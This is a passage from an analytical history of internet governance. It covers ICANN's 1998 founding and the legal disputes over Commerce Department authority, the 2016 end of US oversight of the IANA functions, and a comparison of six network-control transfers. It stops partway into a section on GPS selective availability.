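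Two groups set out to design the corporation. Network Solutions and others started the International Forum on the White Paper, which held public meetings that summer in Reston, Virginia, and in Geneva, Singapore and Buenos Aires. Meanwhile, Postel worked on a draft with Joe Sims, a lawyer at Jones Day.

The forum planned a final meeting in September to agree on one set of rules. IANA refused to attend and said that its own draft should be the starting point. IANA's supporters on the forum's steering committee then disbanded the forum. IANA and Network Solutions negotiated privately and wrote a joint draft that named the new corporation the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers. Milton Mueller, a historian of the domain name system whom Kesan and Shah quote, remarked that a constitutional convention had shrunk to two government contractors negotiating in secret.

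Postel submitted ICANN's papers to Commerce on October 2, along with the names of an interim board he had chosen himself. He told Congress that he had looked for people with excellent reputations who had stayed out of the arguments over domain names. Froomkin writes, less kindly, that the first directors got their seats because they lacked experience in those arguments.

Commerce received four other proposals, including one from the Boston Working Group, which had formed after the forum's last meeting fell through. Commerce allowed ten days for comments. Postel died in October, before Commerce had decided. His nominees met on October 25 and formally constituted the board. On November 25 Commerce signed a memorandum of understanding with ICANN.

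In the memorandum, Commerce and ICANN agreed to work out and test ways of transferring the system, but did not hand it over. In December USC passed the IANA functions, with their staff and assets, to ICANN in an agreement that Commerce had no part in negotiating. Commerce confirmed the arrangement with a contract in February 2000, at no cost to the government.

Commerce had also taken over NSF's agreement with Network Solutions in September 1998, and it amended the agreement the next month. From then on the company needed written direction from a Commerce official before changing anything in the root zone. Control over names and addresses moved as follows:

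| Task | 1985 | 1993 | End of 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying for civilian registration | DCA | NSF | People who registered names |
| Registering civilian names | SRI | Network Solutions | Network Solutions |
| Running the main root server | SRI | Network Solutions | Network Solutions |
| Assigning blocks of addresses | Postel's group at USC | Postel's group at USC | ICANN |
| Approving changes to the list of top-level domains | Postel's group at USC | Postel's group at USC | Commerce |

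### Whether the Commerce Department had the authority

Congress never passed a law that put any agency in charge of the domain name system or authorized ICANN. The Defense Department, NSF and Commerce all relied on their general powers. Members of Congress asked GAO to review Commerce's dealings with ICANN, and in July 2000 GAO mostly sided with Commerce.

The first issue was whether Commerce had to follow formal rulemaking procedures. The Administrative Procedure Act usually requires an agency making a binding rule to publish a draft, take comments and explain its decision, and people can challenge the result in court. GAO concluded that these requirements did not apply because the White Paper was only a general statement of what Commerce planned to do. It acknowledged that Commerce may have led people to expect a more open process by starting with a draft regulation. One expert told GAO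 that Commerce had settled on Postel's group in advance.

GAO also considered whether Commerce had created a government corporation, which requires an act of Congress. In 1998 it had found that the FCC violated this requirement by directing the creation of two corporations to run telephone subsidies. It thought ICANN was different because Postel and his allies had set it up themselves, without Commerce drafting the bylaws or choosing the board. GAO also found that a law allowing joint projects with nonprofits permitted Commerce's agreements with ICANN.

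Froomkin agrees that Commerce probably did not violate the law on government corporations, but argues that its relationship with ICANN was illegal for other reasons. In his view, if ICANN was making policy for Commerce, Commerce was avoiding the Administrative Procedure Act by having a private body write its rules. If ICANN was independent, the government had given a private company power over the public, which he argues the Constitution forbids.

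Froomkin's main example is ICANN's trademark policy. From 1999, anyone who registered a name in .com, .net or .org had to accept arbitration if a trademark owner complained, and the owner chose the arbitration company from ICANN's list. Commerce had recommended something similar in the White Paper, but it never had to defend the idea as a regulation in court. Froomkin writes that "ICANN exists because the Department of Commerce called for it to exist," and notes that it needed Commerce's help at each major step, including getting a reluctant Network Solutions to recognize it.

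Sims and Cynthia Bauerly published a reply arguing that ICANN violated neither the act nor the Constitution. ICANN's defenders have also argued that its legitimacy comes from consensus among the people its policies affect, which they consider a better check than federal procedure. Froomkin answered Sims and Bauerly that the government was still asserting control over the system, and proposed limiting ICANN to technical standards and coordination. Both sides had a stake in the debate. Sims had drafted ICANN's bylaws with Postel, and Froomkin had helped found a group that monitored ICANN and was a director of a company that arbitrated domain disputes.

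The argument that ICANN was founded by consensus is weak. The Commerce Department told GAO that it had judged ICANN the best available partner but had never determined that the proposal represented a consensus. The forum that might have produced a consensus had collapsed after IANA refused to attend.

Froomkin's constitutional claim is the weaker of his two. GAO pointed out that Congress had never given any agency the duty of managing the system, so Commerce was not handing over a statutory duty. Commerce also kept final authority over the root zone. But that authority strengthens his other claim, since a private body whose main decisions need a department's approval looks more like an arm of that department. GAO reviewed how ICANN was created and did not decide whether its later rules counted as government action. The courts did not settle the matter in the Name.Space case either, because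 they ruled only that Network Solutions was immune from antitrust claims for following the government's instructions, and Name.Space had not challenged Commerce's authority over the root zone.

GAO could not say whether Commerce had the power to give ICANN final control of the root server. Doing so might mean giving away government property, which under the Constitution requires a law. After thirty years of contracts with universities and companies, it was hard to tell what the government owned. In June 2000, less than four months before the White Paper's deadline for completing the transition, Commerce's general counsel declined to offer an opinion because the department had "no current plans" to transfer that control.

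## How the United States gave up its oversight of ICANN, 1998 to 2016

The Commerce Department missed its 2000 deadline for ending its oversight of the domain name system by sixteen years. During that time, ICANN carried out the IANA functions under a contract with the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). After buying Network Solutions, Verisign edited the root zone under a separate agreement with NTIA.

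### One change to the root zone

Most changes to the root zone were small repairs. The operator of a top-level domain would replace one of the servers that answered questions about its names, and the root zone had to list the new one. In slides about its part in the process, NTIA (2014) used an invented domain, .ntia, whose operator wanted to drop a server called NS2 and add one called NS4. ICANN's security committee describes the other parties' work in SSAC's *Overview and History of the IANA Functions* (2014). Together they give these steps:

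1. The operator filled in a web form. ICANN confirmed that the domain's official contacts agreed to the change and ran technical checks on the servers.
2. ICANN sent NTIA a digitally signed notice that listed the old and new servers, certified that ICANN had followed its procedures and asked for authorization.
3. NTIA checked that the notice had arrived securely and was complete, then authorized the change by secure email or through a website.
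4. Verisign ran its own checks, edited the root zone, added a digital signature and put the new version where the thirteen root servers could copy it.
5. Verisign sent ICANN and NTIA the serial number of the first version with the change, and ICANN told the operator.

NTIA did not consider whether NS4 was a good choice. In November 2014 it received 99 requests: 47 for changes to the root zone, 30 for changes to a database of contacts and 22 concerning new domains or changes of operator. It answered each one within 24 hours. It had the authority to refuse requests but never did, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Future of Internet Governance*, a 2016 report for members of Congress.

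### Why a clerical check mattered

The check applied to every country's domain, so France needed NTIA's approval to replace a server for .fr. Many governments had come to see their domains as national resources, and SSAC reports that some people thought the approvals infringed on sovereignty, even though NTIA did not judge the content of the requests.

NTIA got more influence from the contract than from the individual checks, because it could give the work to someone else. In March 2012 it canceled a competition for the contract, saying no bid met its requirements, although ICANN had been doing the work for twelve years. ICANN won the second round that July. The Congressional Research Service calls NTIA's role a "backstop," meaning the government could step in if ICANN went bankrupt, failed at its work or came under the control of one group.

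The United States also influenced ICANN informally. In August 2005 ICANN was close to approving .xxx, a domain for pornography. The head of NTIA wrote to ask for a delay, citing thousands of complaints from the public, and ICANN's board put off its decision. The chair of the Governmental Advisory Committee, through which countries advise the board, had also asked for more time, so the American letter may not have been decisive. But the United States was the only government on that committee that also held ICANN's contract.

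### Why the arrangement lasted eighteen years

ICANN's early troubles gave Commerce a reason to delay giving up oversight. In 2000 ICANN let internet users around the world elect five directors, but then abolished those seats. In February 2002 its president, Stuart Lynn, warned that it would fail without deep reform. It was short of money, and most managers of country domains had not signed agreements with it. Milton Mueller's 2025 history, *Declaring Independence in Cyberspace*, attributes the persistence of American control partly to this instability, according to a summary by the Internet Governance Project, Mueller's research group.

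ICANN's weakness explains the early delay better than the later one. Commerce loosened its general supervision in steps, replacing the 1998 memorandum with a lighter agreement in 2006 and another in 2009 that either side could leave at any time, but it kept the IANA contract and its final say over the root zone. In June 2005 the government announced that it would keep approving changes to the root zone, which contradicted the 1998 White Paper's promise to end its role. CircleID reported that in 2008, after discussions at an ICANN meeting in Paris, NTIA's acting head, Meredith Baker, told ICANN that the department was not discussing any change in the three parties' roles and had no plans to do so.

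Other governments had objected to US oversight from early on. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Internet Governance and the Domain Name System*, countries agreed at the UN's first World Summit on the Information Society, in December 2003, to study how to make internet governance more international. The working group that did the study reported in July 2005 that no single government should have a preeminent role. Under three of the four models it offered, an intergovernmental body would have replaced or supervised ICANN.

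The United States refused to transfer control to any international body. The European Union at first supported the American position but moved toward the other side in September 2005. On the eve of the second summit, held in Tunis that November, the United States, the EU and more than 100 other countries agreed to leave ICANN and the American role as they were. In return, the UN set up the Internet Governance Forum, an annual meeting with no power to make decisions.

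The pressure continued after the compromise. India later proposed a UN committee of 50 countries for internet policy. At a telecommunications treaty conference in Dubai in December 2012, Russia, China, Saudi Arabia, Algeria and Sudan supported a proposal to give governments the right to manage internet names and numbers. They withdrew it, but the United States still refused to sign the treaty. By then American officials were in an awkward position, arguing against government control of the internet while their own government approved every change to the root zone.

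### The Snowden disclosures and the 2014 announcement

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, leaked documents showing the scale of American surveillance of internet communications. The disclosures made it much harder to present the United States as a neutral caretaker of the root zone, even though the surveillance did not involve the zone and approving changes to it gave NTIA no access to anyone's messages.

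On October 7, 2013, the heads of ICANN and the main technical organizations met in Montevideo and called for faster globalization of ICANN and the IANA functions, with all governments taking part on an equal footing. ICANN's president, Fadi Chehadé, then met Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff, whose communications the US National Security Agency had reportedly monitored. They planned a conference on internet governance in São Paulo for April 2014.

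NTIA announced on March 14, 2014, less than six weeks before that conference, that it intended to give up its role. It asked ICANN to bring together the people and organizations concerned to write a plan. The plan needed broad support, and it had to:

- support the multistakeholder model, in which companies, engineers, civil society groups and governments make policy together;
- keep the domain name system secure and stable;
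- meet the needs of the people and organizations that used the IANA services;
- keep the internet open.

NTIA also said that it would not accept a plan that put a government or an intergovernmental organization in its place.

NTIA's *Q and A on IANA Stewardship Transition* (2016) presents the decision to give up oversight as the last step of a policy dating from 1998. It also says that the American role had long irritated foreign governments, and that their calls for a UN takeover would grow if the United States stayed. The goal did date from 1998, but the Commerce Department had set it aside in 2005 and again in 2008, so Snowden's disclosures probably determined the timing.

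### Writing the plan

A coordination group of 30 people from 13 communities ran the drafting. It asked the users of each IANA function to write their own part. The organizations that handle addresses and protocol numbers finished theirs by January 2015, because they already made their own policy and hired ICANN only to keep the records. The regional address registries proposed to sign a contract with ICANN themselves, with agreed levels of service.

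Domain names took longer because ICANN both made the policy and kept the records, so without NTIA nobody outside ICANN would check its work. A group of 19 members and 115 other participants debated whether to create a separate organization to hold the contract or let ICANN supervise itself under stronger rules, and settled on a mixture. ICANN would create a subsidiary, now named Public Technical Identifiers, to do the IANA work under contract. A committee of the subsidiary's customers would monitor its performance, and periodic reviews could lead to moving the work elsewhere, which partly replaced NTIA's power to choose a different contractor.

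The transition removed the requirement that changes to the root zone be approved and did not replace it. ICANN and Verisign proposed running a full copy of the root zone system in which the step that had authorized changes would only confirm that each request was genuine. They tested this parallel system for 90 days and finished in July 2016. NTIA called the removal of the approval requirement the only technical change in the transition.

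A second group worked on making ICANN answerable to its community. In August 2015 it proposed making the community a legal member of ICANN, because California law gives a nonprofit's members broad rights, including some rights to sue. The board objected that this would be risky and untested. The group settled for making the community a "designator," a weaker legal status that carries the power to appoint and remove directors, and wrote the community's other powers into the bylaws.

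The result was the Empowered Community, which consists of five of ICANN's constituent groups. They represent the address registries, the country domains, the generic domains such as .com, ordinary users and governments. They can together:

- reject ICANN's budget and its strategic plans;
- reject changes to ordinary bylaws, and block changes to the most important ones by withholding approval;
- remove one director or the whole board;
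- inspect ICANN's books;
- start an independent review, whose outcome binds ICANN.

At least four of the five groups must agree to reject a budget or remove the whole board. This threshold makes it hard for one faction to paralyze ICANN, but it also makes the groups' strongest powers hard to use.

The group then tested its proposals on paper against 37 possible failures, such as insolvency, a lawsuit or capture by one faction. ICANN's board sent the completed plan to NTIA on March 10, 2016, and NTIA approved it on June 9.

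### The case against the transfer

The opponents, led in the Senate by Ted Cruz of Texas, argued that the contract had reassured users that somebody could intervene if ICANN went wrong, and that the United States could not regain the contract after giving it up. They also argued that ICANN might have behaved differently if NTIA had lacked the power to refuse its requests, even though NTIA had never used that power.

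They also feared that authoritarian governments would gain influence over ICANN and use it for censorship. NTIA answered that governments would still only advise the board, that their officials could not be voting directors, and that outside experts it had hired thought a takeover extremely unlikely. It also claimed that nothing in the plan increased the role of governments. That was too strong, because the Governmental Advisory Committee gained a place in the Empowered Community, and the board would now need a 60 percent vote, up from a simple majority, to reject the committee's consensus advice.

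The plan limited both gains. The higher threshold applied only to advice that no government had formally opposed, so any government, including the United States, could keep the threshold from applying by formally objecting. The committee also could not take part in community challenges to decisions based on its own advice.

Some who accepted the transition in principle wanted to extend the contract while ICANN tried out the new rules, since questions about human rights and which country's law should apply were still open. NTIA replied that there was nothing to try out, as the community's powers were a last resort it hoped nobody would ever use. This was one of its weaker answers, because an extension would at least have kept a fallback while ICANN settled the open questions. NTIA could have extended the contract until September 2019.

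Supporters' strongest argument against delay was that another postponement would convince other countries that the United States never meant to give up its oversight, and would help those who wanted a UN body in charge. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the US Chamber of Commerce signed a letter supporting the plan, and Human Rights Watch backed it. On balance, the supporters had the better case, because American leverage depended on other countries continuing to accept the American list, and opponents had little to say about how to preserve that acceptance.

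### Congress, the courts and the expiry

Congress slowed the transfer by restricting NTIA's spending. A law of December 2014 barred NTIA from using fiscal year 2015 funds to give up its responsibility for the root zone and the IANA functions. A second law extended the ban through fiscal year 2016 but stated that it would not apply in fiscal year 2017, which began on October 1, 2016. NTIA had already extended its contract with ICANN by a year, to September 30, 2016.

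When NTIA confirmed in August that it would let the contract lapse, TechFreedom, a Washington think tank, called this a direct violation of the ban on spending money to give up its oversight role (CircleID, 2016). TechFreedom had a point about the preparations, since NTIA staff had worked on them while the ban was in force. But the role itself ended at the same time as the ban.

The House had voted 378 to 25 in June 2015 for the DOTCOM Act, which would have let the transfer go ahead after NTIA certified that the plan met its conditions and Congress had been given 30 legislative days to review it. The Senate never passed the bill. Cruz's June 2016 bill would have prohibited the transfer unless Congress approved it by law. The House Appropriations Committee also proposed renewing the spending ban, but the funding law of September 29 left the ban out.

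Another objection was that NTIA was giving away government property without an act of Congress, an issue GAO had left open in 2000. In September 2016 GAO concluded that the domain name system and the root zone file were probably not government property, according to CircleID's *GAO Rules IANA Transition Not a Transfer of Government Property* (2016).

The attorneys general of Arizona, Nevada, Oklahoma and Texas sued anyway on September 28. They made the property argument, said NTIA should have followed federal rulemaking procedures, and warned that ICANN could interfere with free speech or with the states' websites. George Hanks, a federal judge in Galveston, refused to stop the transfer on September 30, and the contract expired at midnight.

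The government kept some influence. It still sits on the Governmental Advisory Committee, with the same formal standing as other countries. ICANN is a California corporation, so American courts and sanctions law still apply to it. NTIA removed its approval of root zone changes from its agreement with Verisign but kept the agreement, which limits what the company can charge for .com names.

### How ICANN has worked since

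The technical work has continued without NTIA. One demanding task is replacing the root zone's main cryptographic key. Computers use this key to check that nobody has altered the root zone, so those without the new key may stop being able to look up domain names. ICANN made the latest switch on October 11, 2026, and announced four days later that it had gone as planned, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from JPRS, the company that runs Japan's .jp domain. ICANN was still assessing reports that the change had affected some systems, and plans to revoke the old key in January 2027.

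The fear that governments would use ICANN against each other has had one clear test. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the Ukrainian government asked ICANN to revoke .ru. ICANN refused, saying that its job was to keep the internet working, not to punish anyone. Mueller concludes in his book that the private model has kept the registries out of geopolitical struggles. He has long favored this model, but ICANN's refusal supports his conclusion.

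The proposed sale of .org tested whether ICANN would resist financial pressure. In November 2019 the Internet Society, a nonprofit, agreed to sell the .org registry to Ethos Capital, a new investment firm, for $1.135 billion. ICANN had lifted the limits on .org prices a few months earlier, and its former president, Chehadé, was advising Ethos. Nonprofits that used .org names protested that a for-profit owner could raise prices or give in to demands for censorship.

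The change of owner needed ICANN's consent. On April 15, 2020, California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, who supervised the state's nonprofits, urged ICANN to refuse. About two weeks later the board refused, citing the loss of the registry's nonprofit status and the $360 million of debt it would take on. Most of .org's defenders wanted this outcome, but it was not a success for the 2016 reforms, because the Empowered Community had no power to veto a sale and the strongest outside pressure came from a government official.

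ICANN's independent reviews, in which outside arbitrators decide whether the board broke ICANN's bylaws, have drawn more criticism. Sophia Bekele, whose company applied for .africa, argues in CircleID's *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory* that applicants can win and still get nothing. Her company won its review, but ICANN gave .africa to a rival. The applicant for .inc, .llc and .llp also won, and ICANN had to pay it $235,000 in fees, but it did not get the domains. In January 2026 a panel dismissed an eleven-year-old case over .persiangulf because the company that brought it had ceased to exist in 2018 without anyone noticing.

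Bekele has a personal stake, and her list overrepresents unsuccessful applicants. The company behind .xxx won the first such review in 2010 and got its domain the next year. Amazon won in 2017, and ICANN added .amazon to the root zone in 2020, although Bekele attributes this to political intervention. Most of her cases also began before the 2016 rules made the results binding. Still, a panel can find a violation but does not award the domain, so an applicant may spend years on a case and then depend on the same board. CircleID's *ICANN Accountability Without gTLD Remedies Is Just Documentation* raises this problem for applicants in the 2026 round of new top-level domains.

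The periodic reviews of ICANN as a whole are also changing. The 2009 agreement with the Commerce Department required them, and the community moved them into the bylaws in 2016 so that they would continue after American oversight ended. The four reviews cover accountability, security, registration data and competition. They overlapped, ran late and wore out the volunteers, and in May 2025 the board asked for a redesign.

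In June 2026 a working group proposed having only two regular reviews, with others when needed. ICANN's *Public Comment Summary Report* (2026) counts 23 responses. Many supported the outline, but several groups wanted to keep a separate security review, and some worried that a new committee choosing the topics would become a gatekeeper. Domain Brief's *Eine ICANN-Arbeitsgruppe will die Überprüfungen auf zwei feste Formate reduzieren*, from a German trade newsletter, describes a second draft with an accountability review every five years, which would also cover security and registration data, and a review of ICANN's structure every fifteen years. The committee could only make recommendations. Comments are open until December 22, 2026, and the final report is due by March 2027.

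The proposal would reduce duplicated work, but a fifteen-year gap is nearly as long as the whole period of American oversight. The proposal requires a bylaw change, which the Empowered Community can block.

### What the military still runs

The Defense Department kept the parts of the system that serve its own users. Its Network Information Center runs .mil, which is reserved for the US military. The department also holds about a dozen of the 256 equal blocks that make up the original internet address space, close to 5 percent of the total.

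The military also operates two of the thirteen root servers, one through the Defense Information Systems Agency, the successor to DCA, and one through the Army's research laboratory. Both serve the public as well as the military, using copies of the root zone that Verisign publishes. Computers that check the zone's digital signature would reject a copy that an operator had altered. The military therefore helps distribute the root zone but does not decide what it contains.

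Congress worried about the Defense Department's domains and addresses during the transfer. In the defense authorization law of December 2014, it advised the secretary of defense to support the plan only with assurances about them. In June 2016 NTIA and ICANN exchanged letters agreeing that nobody could reassign .mil or .gov without the US government's written approval. Critics wanted a binding contract, which is stronger than a letter. But ICANN's ordinary procedures already required the current operator's consent to a reassignment, so the letters mostly confirmed a protection that .mil already had.

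## Why some transfers were orderly and others were fought over

Whether a transfer started a political fight did not depend on how much technical trouble it caused users. The 1983 split caused the most technical trouble of the six, but hardly anyone disputed the decision. In 2016 senators and state attorneys general tried to block the end of American oversight, though the root zone kept working as before.

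The ratings below cover six features that might explain the difference. They are judgments, and another reader could reasonably change several of them.

| Feature | 1975: ARPANET to DCA | 1983 and 1990: split and shutdown | 1993: name registration | 1995: backbone | 1998: ICANN | 2016: end of US oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement already running | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
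| Clear legal authority | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Resource only one body can control | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Large money at stake at the time | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Open process | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Military kept what it needed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public fight | Little | Little | Little until 1995, then sharp | Sharp until 1993, then little | Sharp and long | Sharp but short |

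### Reasons for the ratings

A replacement counts as running if it already worked when the old arrangement ended. In 1975 BBN and the other contractors kept working under DCA. MILNET did not exist until DCA divided the ARPANET in 1983, but researchers had NSFNET by the time the ARPANET shut down in 1990. Network Solutions was registering names before its NSF agreement began in 1993. Commercial carriers had sold backbone service for years before NSFNET closed. ICANN was a new organization with an untested board in 1998, though it inherited Postel's staff. By 2016 it had done the IANA work for almost eighteen years.

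Legal authority was clear in 1975, 1983 and 1990 because the Defense Department was rearranging or closing its own network. A 1991 law gave NSF oversight of the government's networking, but nobody had settled who owned the name registry. The 1992 law on commercial traffic did not settle who should own a backbone. No law provided for ICANN. Congress let its ban on the 2016 transfer lapse without approving the transfer.

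More than one body could run a network like the ARPANET. Telenet was building a similar one in 1975, and DCA split the ARPANET into two networks in 1983. Backbones can also run side by side, as they did in 1995. But .com can have only one master list, which Network Solutions kept from 1993, and the root zone, which was at issue in 1998 and 2016, needs a single editor.

The money at stake helps explain why some transfers were orderly and others were fought over. In 1975 the ARPANET cost its sponsors about $3.4 million a year, and AT&T did not want to take it over. Neither the 1983 split that created MILNET nor the ARPANET's shutdown in 1990 gave anyone a business to sell. In 1993 NSF expected to pay about $1 million a year for domain name registration. By 1995 carriers were competing for a growing commercial market, and less than two years after ICANN's founding VeriSign agreed to pay $21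 billion for Network Solutions. The 2016 transfer of IANA oversight moved little money because Verisign kept .com.

The transfers also differed in how open they were. ARPA and DCA settled the 1975 transfer between themselves, and users learned of the split and the shutdown only after they had been decided. NSF chose Network Solutions from several bidders but approved its 1995 fees without inviting competition. NSF also granted ANS's privileges in private, then published its plans for replacing the backbone. The Commerce Department took public comments before ICANN was founded, but IANA and Network Solutions negotiated the design in private. More than a hundred people helped draft the 2016 plan for domain names.

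The military kept what it needed in every transfer. It kept the whole network in 1975 and got MILNET in 1983. It kept .mil when civilian registration moved to NSF, and its traffic did not depend on NSFNET. It also kept its root servers and address blocks through the 1998 and 2016 transfers.

### Which features track the fights

The best predictor of a fight over a transfer was whether someone had exclusive control of something valuable. Name registration provides the clearest evidence. From 1993 to 1995 one company kept the only list of .com names, and few people minded. A fight began when NSF let the company charge for registrations in September 1995, although the company, the registry and the uncertain legal position had not changed.

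The backbone also fits, although ANS's exclusive position came from NSF's permission rather than from the technology, since anyone with enough money could build a backbone. The dispute eased after ANS connected to its competitors and NSF divided up the work.

The 2016 transfer fits less well, because the root zone brought its editor no large income. Opponents objected for political reasons, especially the risk of foreign censorship. The pattern fits all six cases if political value counts along with money, but this broader pattern is easier to satisfy.

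Unclear legal authority correlates with the fights almost as closely, but it seems to have prolonged them more than it caused them. In 1993, too, nobody had settled who was in charge of the root zone, and this did no visible harm until companies wanted new domains.

Having a replacement already running protects users but does not prevent fights. The only serious disruption came in 1983, when many hosts were not ready for the split. The quietest transfers were the most closed, contrary to what advocates of openness might expect. They took place mostly inside one department, where few outsiders had anything to lose. The military kept what it needed in all six cases, so that cannot explain why they differed, though it may explain why the Defense Department gave up control each time.

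### Kesan and Shah's three causes

Kesan and Shah offer the most developed general explanation. They studied the backbone and the domain name system up to 2001 and blamed the problems with both on unfair procedure, poor management of competition and neglect of technical design. Because these causes appeared in both cases, they expected them to recur in later privatizations. However, they sought to explain weak competition rather than public conflict, and they assumed from the start that privatization was the right policy.

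The argument about procedure fits the ANS affair, the 1995 fees and the founding of ICANN, where officials or contractors made important choices without telling the public. It does not fit 1975 or 1983, when closed decisions caused little protest, or 2016, when an open process ended in court. The backbone is the best evidence for it, because the same agency dealt with many of the same companies and met much less resistance once it began publishing its plans. But ANS lost its special position over the same period, so openness may not fully explain the drop in resistance.

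Their most useful point about competition concerns the type of contract. NSF hired both Merit and Network Solutions under cooperative agreements, which agencies use to support a public purpose rather than to buy something for the government. These agreements do not have to follow the usual procurement rules, and GAO does not hear disputes about them. A contractor can also end up owning intellectual property from the project. NSF's agreements did not cover what would happen if the work became commercially valuable, so NSF had no answer ready when ANS began selling access or when Network Solutions claimed to own the registration records. This matches the pattern in the table, since the missing terms mattered only after there was money to claim.

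Kesan and Shah also noticed that NSF favored no single company when it redesigned the backbone. They think this was because the candidates, such as MCI and Sprint, were large firms that had lobbied for years, while Network Solutions competed with small startups that had little political influence. That is plausible, but they do not show that lobbying changed any particular decision.

Their third cause concerns "Code," their term for the hardware and software that shape what people can do online, much as laws do. They argue that competition needs both suitable technology and suitable rules. In their view, NSF changed the backbone's design without adding the interconnection rule it needed. With domain names, the government wrote rules that let many companies sell .com names but left the single registry in place. They also argue that NSF missed its one chance to build better security and privacy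 into the network.

This explains the congestion and market power that followed the backbone's closing, but not the political fights. The 1992 hearing took place before the redesign, and the complaints about access points came mostly after the transfer. Attention to design also does not guarantee a smooth change, since DCA spent years on the design of the 1983 split and many hosts still failed their tests. A better design could not have removed the conflict over the root zone either. New top-level domains would have given customers more choice, but somebody would still have had to decide which ones to add.

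### Other explanations

Low stakes, rather than any of these features, could explain the quiet transfers. In 1983 most people had never heard of the internet. By 2001, according to Kesan and Shah, more than 100 million Americans were using it. The fights also came later, so almost anything that grew over time would correlate with them. But the ANS dispute reached Congress in 1992, before most of the public was online, so a few companies with money at stake were enough to start a fight.

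Both parties' belief in deregulation explains where control went better than it explains how much people fought. *The Internet as a public utility* (2023), from the Asia-Pacific address registry APNIC, describes growing frustration with telephone monopolies in the 1970s. MCI had begun challenging AT&T in 1966 with a plan for a microwave link between Chicago and St. Louis. The challenge led to an antitrust settlement that split off AT&T's local companies and opened long-distance service to competitors. Without that challenge, MCI could hardly have supplied cheap lines for NSFNET twenty years later, and NSF would have had fewer carriers to hand the traffic to.

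Support for privatization does not explain which transfers were orderly. Republican and Democratic administrations both backed a private internet, in the 1989 White House plan and in Clinton's 1997 directive. Nearly everyone in the ANS dispute wanted a commercial backbone, but they still fought over who would benefit. Deregulation also cannot explain the 1975 transfer, which put ARPANET under a military operator.

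Trust in a few engineers helped the system run for years without clear rules. Postel's informal authority kept the technical work steady and probably helps explain why the legal gaps caused so little trouble before 1995. That trust did not settle arguments with trademark owners or Network Solutions, which had never depended on his approval, and ICANN had to manage without it after his death.

Luck is harder to assess, but several outcomes depended on events that nobody planned. If AT&T had accepted Roberts's offer, a monopoly would have owned the first packet network. If AUTODIN II had worked, the military might have left the ARPANET for a separate system, and DCA would have had less reason to force every site onto TCP/IP. If Congress had put the spending ban into its funding law of September 29, 2016, the transfer would probably not have happened two days later. These events don't refute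 the pattern about exclusive control, but the pattern could hold partly because they turned out as they did.

### Limits of the comparison

Six cases from one country are too few to establish a rule, and the cases are linked. Network Solutions got the registry through a defense contract and kept it under NSF, which gave it a position ICANN's founders could not ignore. The conflict of 1998 was therefore partly a result of the 1993 transfer.

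The features were chosen after the events, so a good fit is less impressive. If a coin toss decided whether each case had a feature, that feature would have a 1 in 64 chance of matching a yes-or-no record of conflict in all six cases. With twenty such features, the chance of at least one perfect match would be about 27 percent.

All six transfers also went ahead, so they cannot show what happens when the military keeps control. The Global Positioning System (GPS) is an example of that, since the armed forces still run it and civilians worldwide depend on it.

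### GPS before and after 1983

GPS satellites broadcast the time and their own positions. A receiver works out its distance from each satellite by timing the signal:

distance = speed of light × (arrival time − sending time − receiver's clock error)

A GPS receiver must calculate its three coordinates and the error in its own clock, so it needs signals from at least four satellites. The calculation also gives it very precise time, which is mainly what banks, telephone networks and power grids use GPS for.

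Many accounts date civilian use of GPS to September 1, 1983, when a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, which had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people aboard. On September 16, the White House (1983) announced that the United States was prepared to offer GPS to civilian aircraft "when it becomes operational in 1988." House Energy and Commerce Committee staff repeated the usual account in a memo for the *Subcommittee on Communications and Technology Hearing on June 4, 2026* (2026), writing that President Ronald Reagan made GPS available for civilian aviation in 1983.

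In April 1973 William Clements, the deputy secretary of defense, ordered the program that became GPS and told its designers to consider civilian needs. The Space Review's *The origin of civilian uses of GPS* quotes the order and a 1974 plan for an unencrypted signal that anyone could use. The Defense Department announced a policy of civilian access in 1981.

Weeden (2025), a former Air Force officer at a nonprofit that advises the government on space programs, found no presidential directive behind Reagan's 1983 promise of civilian access to GPS. Former officials could not recall the promise changing any part of the program. But several said that officials kept citing it in later arguments between agencies, so it gave civilian users political protection. It did not speed up the satellite deployment, and GPS reached full capacity only in April 1995.

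### Blurring the civilian signal

The military added random errors to the open GPS signal, a practice it called selective availability, to keep an enemy from using the signal for accurate weapons. According to RAND's *A Policy Direction for the Global Positioning System*, civilian positions were accurate to about 100 meters, while the encrypted military signal was accurate to 20 meters or better. A timing error of a third of a millionth of a second is enough to shift a measured distance by 100 meters.

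Civilians found a way around the errors. A ground station at a known location can compare its true position with the one GPS gives and broadcast the difference to nearby receivers. The Coast Guard ran a network of such stations for ships, and the Transportation Department planned to send corrections to aircraft by satellite, so federal money was being spent to remove errors that the Defense Department was adding deliberately.

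Congress ordered an independent study of GPS, which the Defense Department paid for. The National Academy of Public Administration and the National Research Council published it as *The Global Positioning System* (1995). James Schlesinger, a former defense secretary, led one of the study's two groups. The report recommended that the department keep running and funding GPS but turn off the blurring, which corrections had largely defeated, and learn to block the signals locally in wartime instead. According to the report, the blurring made foreign governments doubt the American commitment and encouraged them to consider their own systems.

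That advice preserved the military's real interest, denying GPS to an enemy. In March 1996 President Clinton's administration adopted much of it, promising to end the blurring within ten years and giving the military time to develop the alternative. The blurring stopped after four years, on May 1, 2000, and civilian positions became up to ten times more accurate overnight. Clinton explained in his *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* (2000) that the defense secretary had recommended the change, that the harm would be minimal according to threat assessments, and that the military had shown it could deny GPS over a single region.

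The government could still have turned the errors back on. According to its page *Selective Availability*, it issued a notice after the attacks of September 11, 2001, that its policy had not changed, and in 2007 it decided to buy new satellites that lacked the feature. The promise became hard to reverse only with the 2007 decision.

### The joint committee

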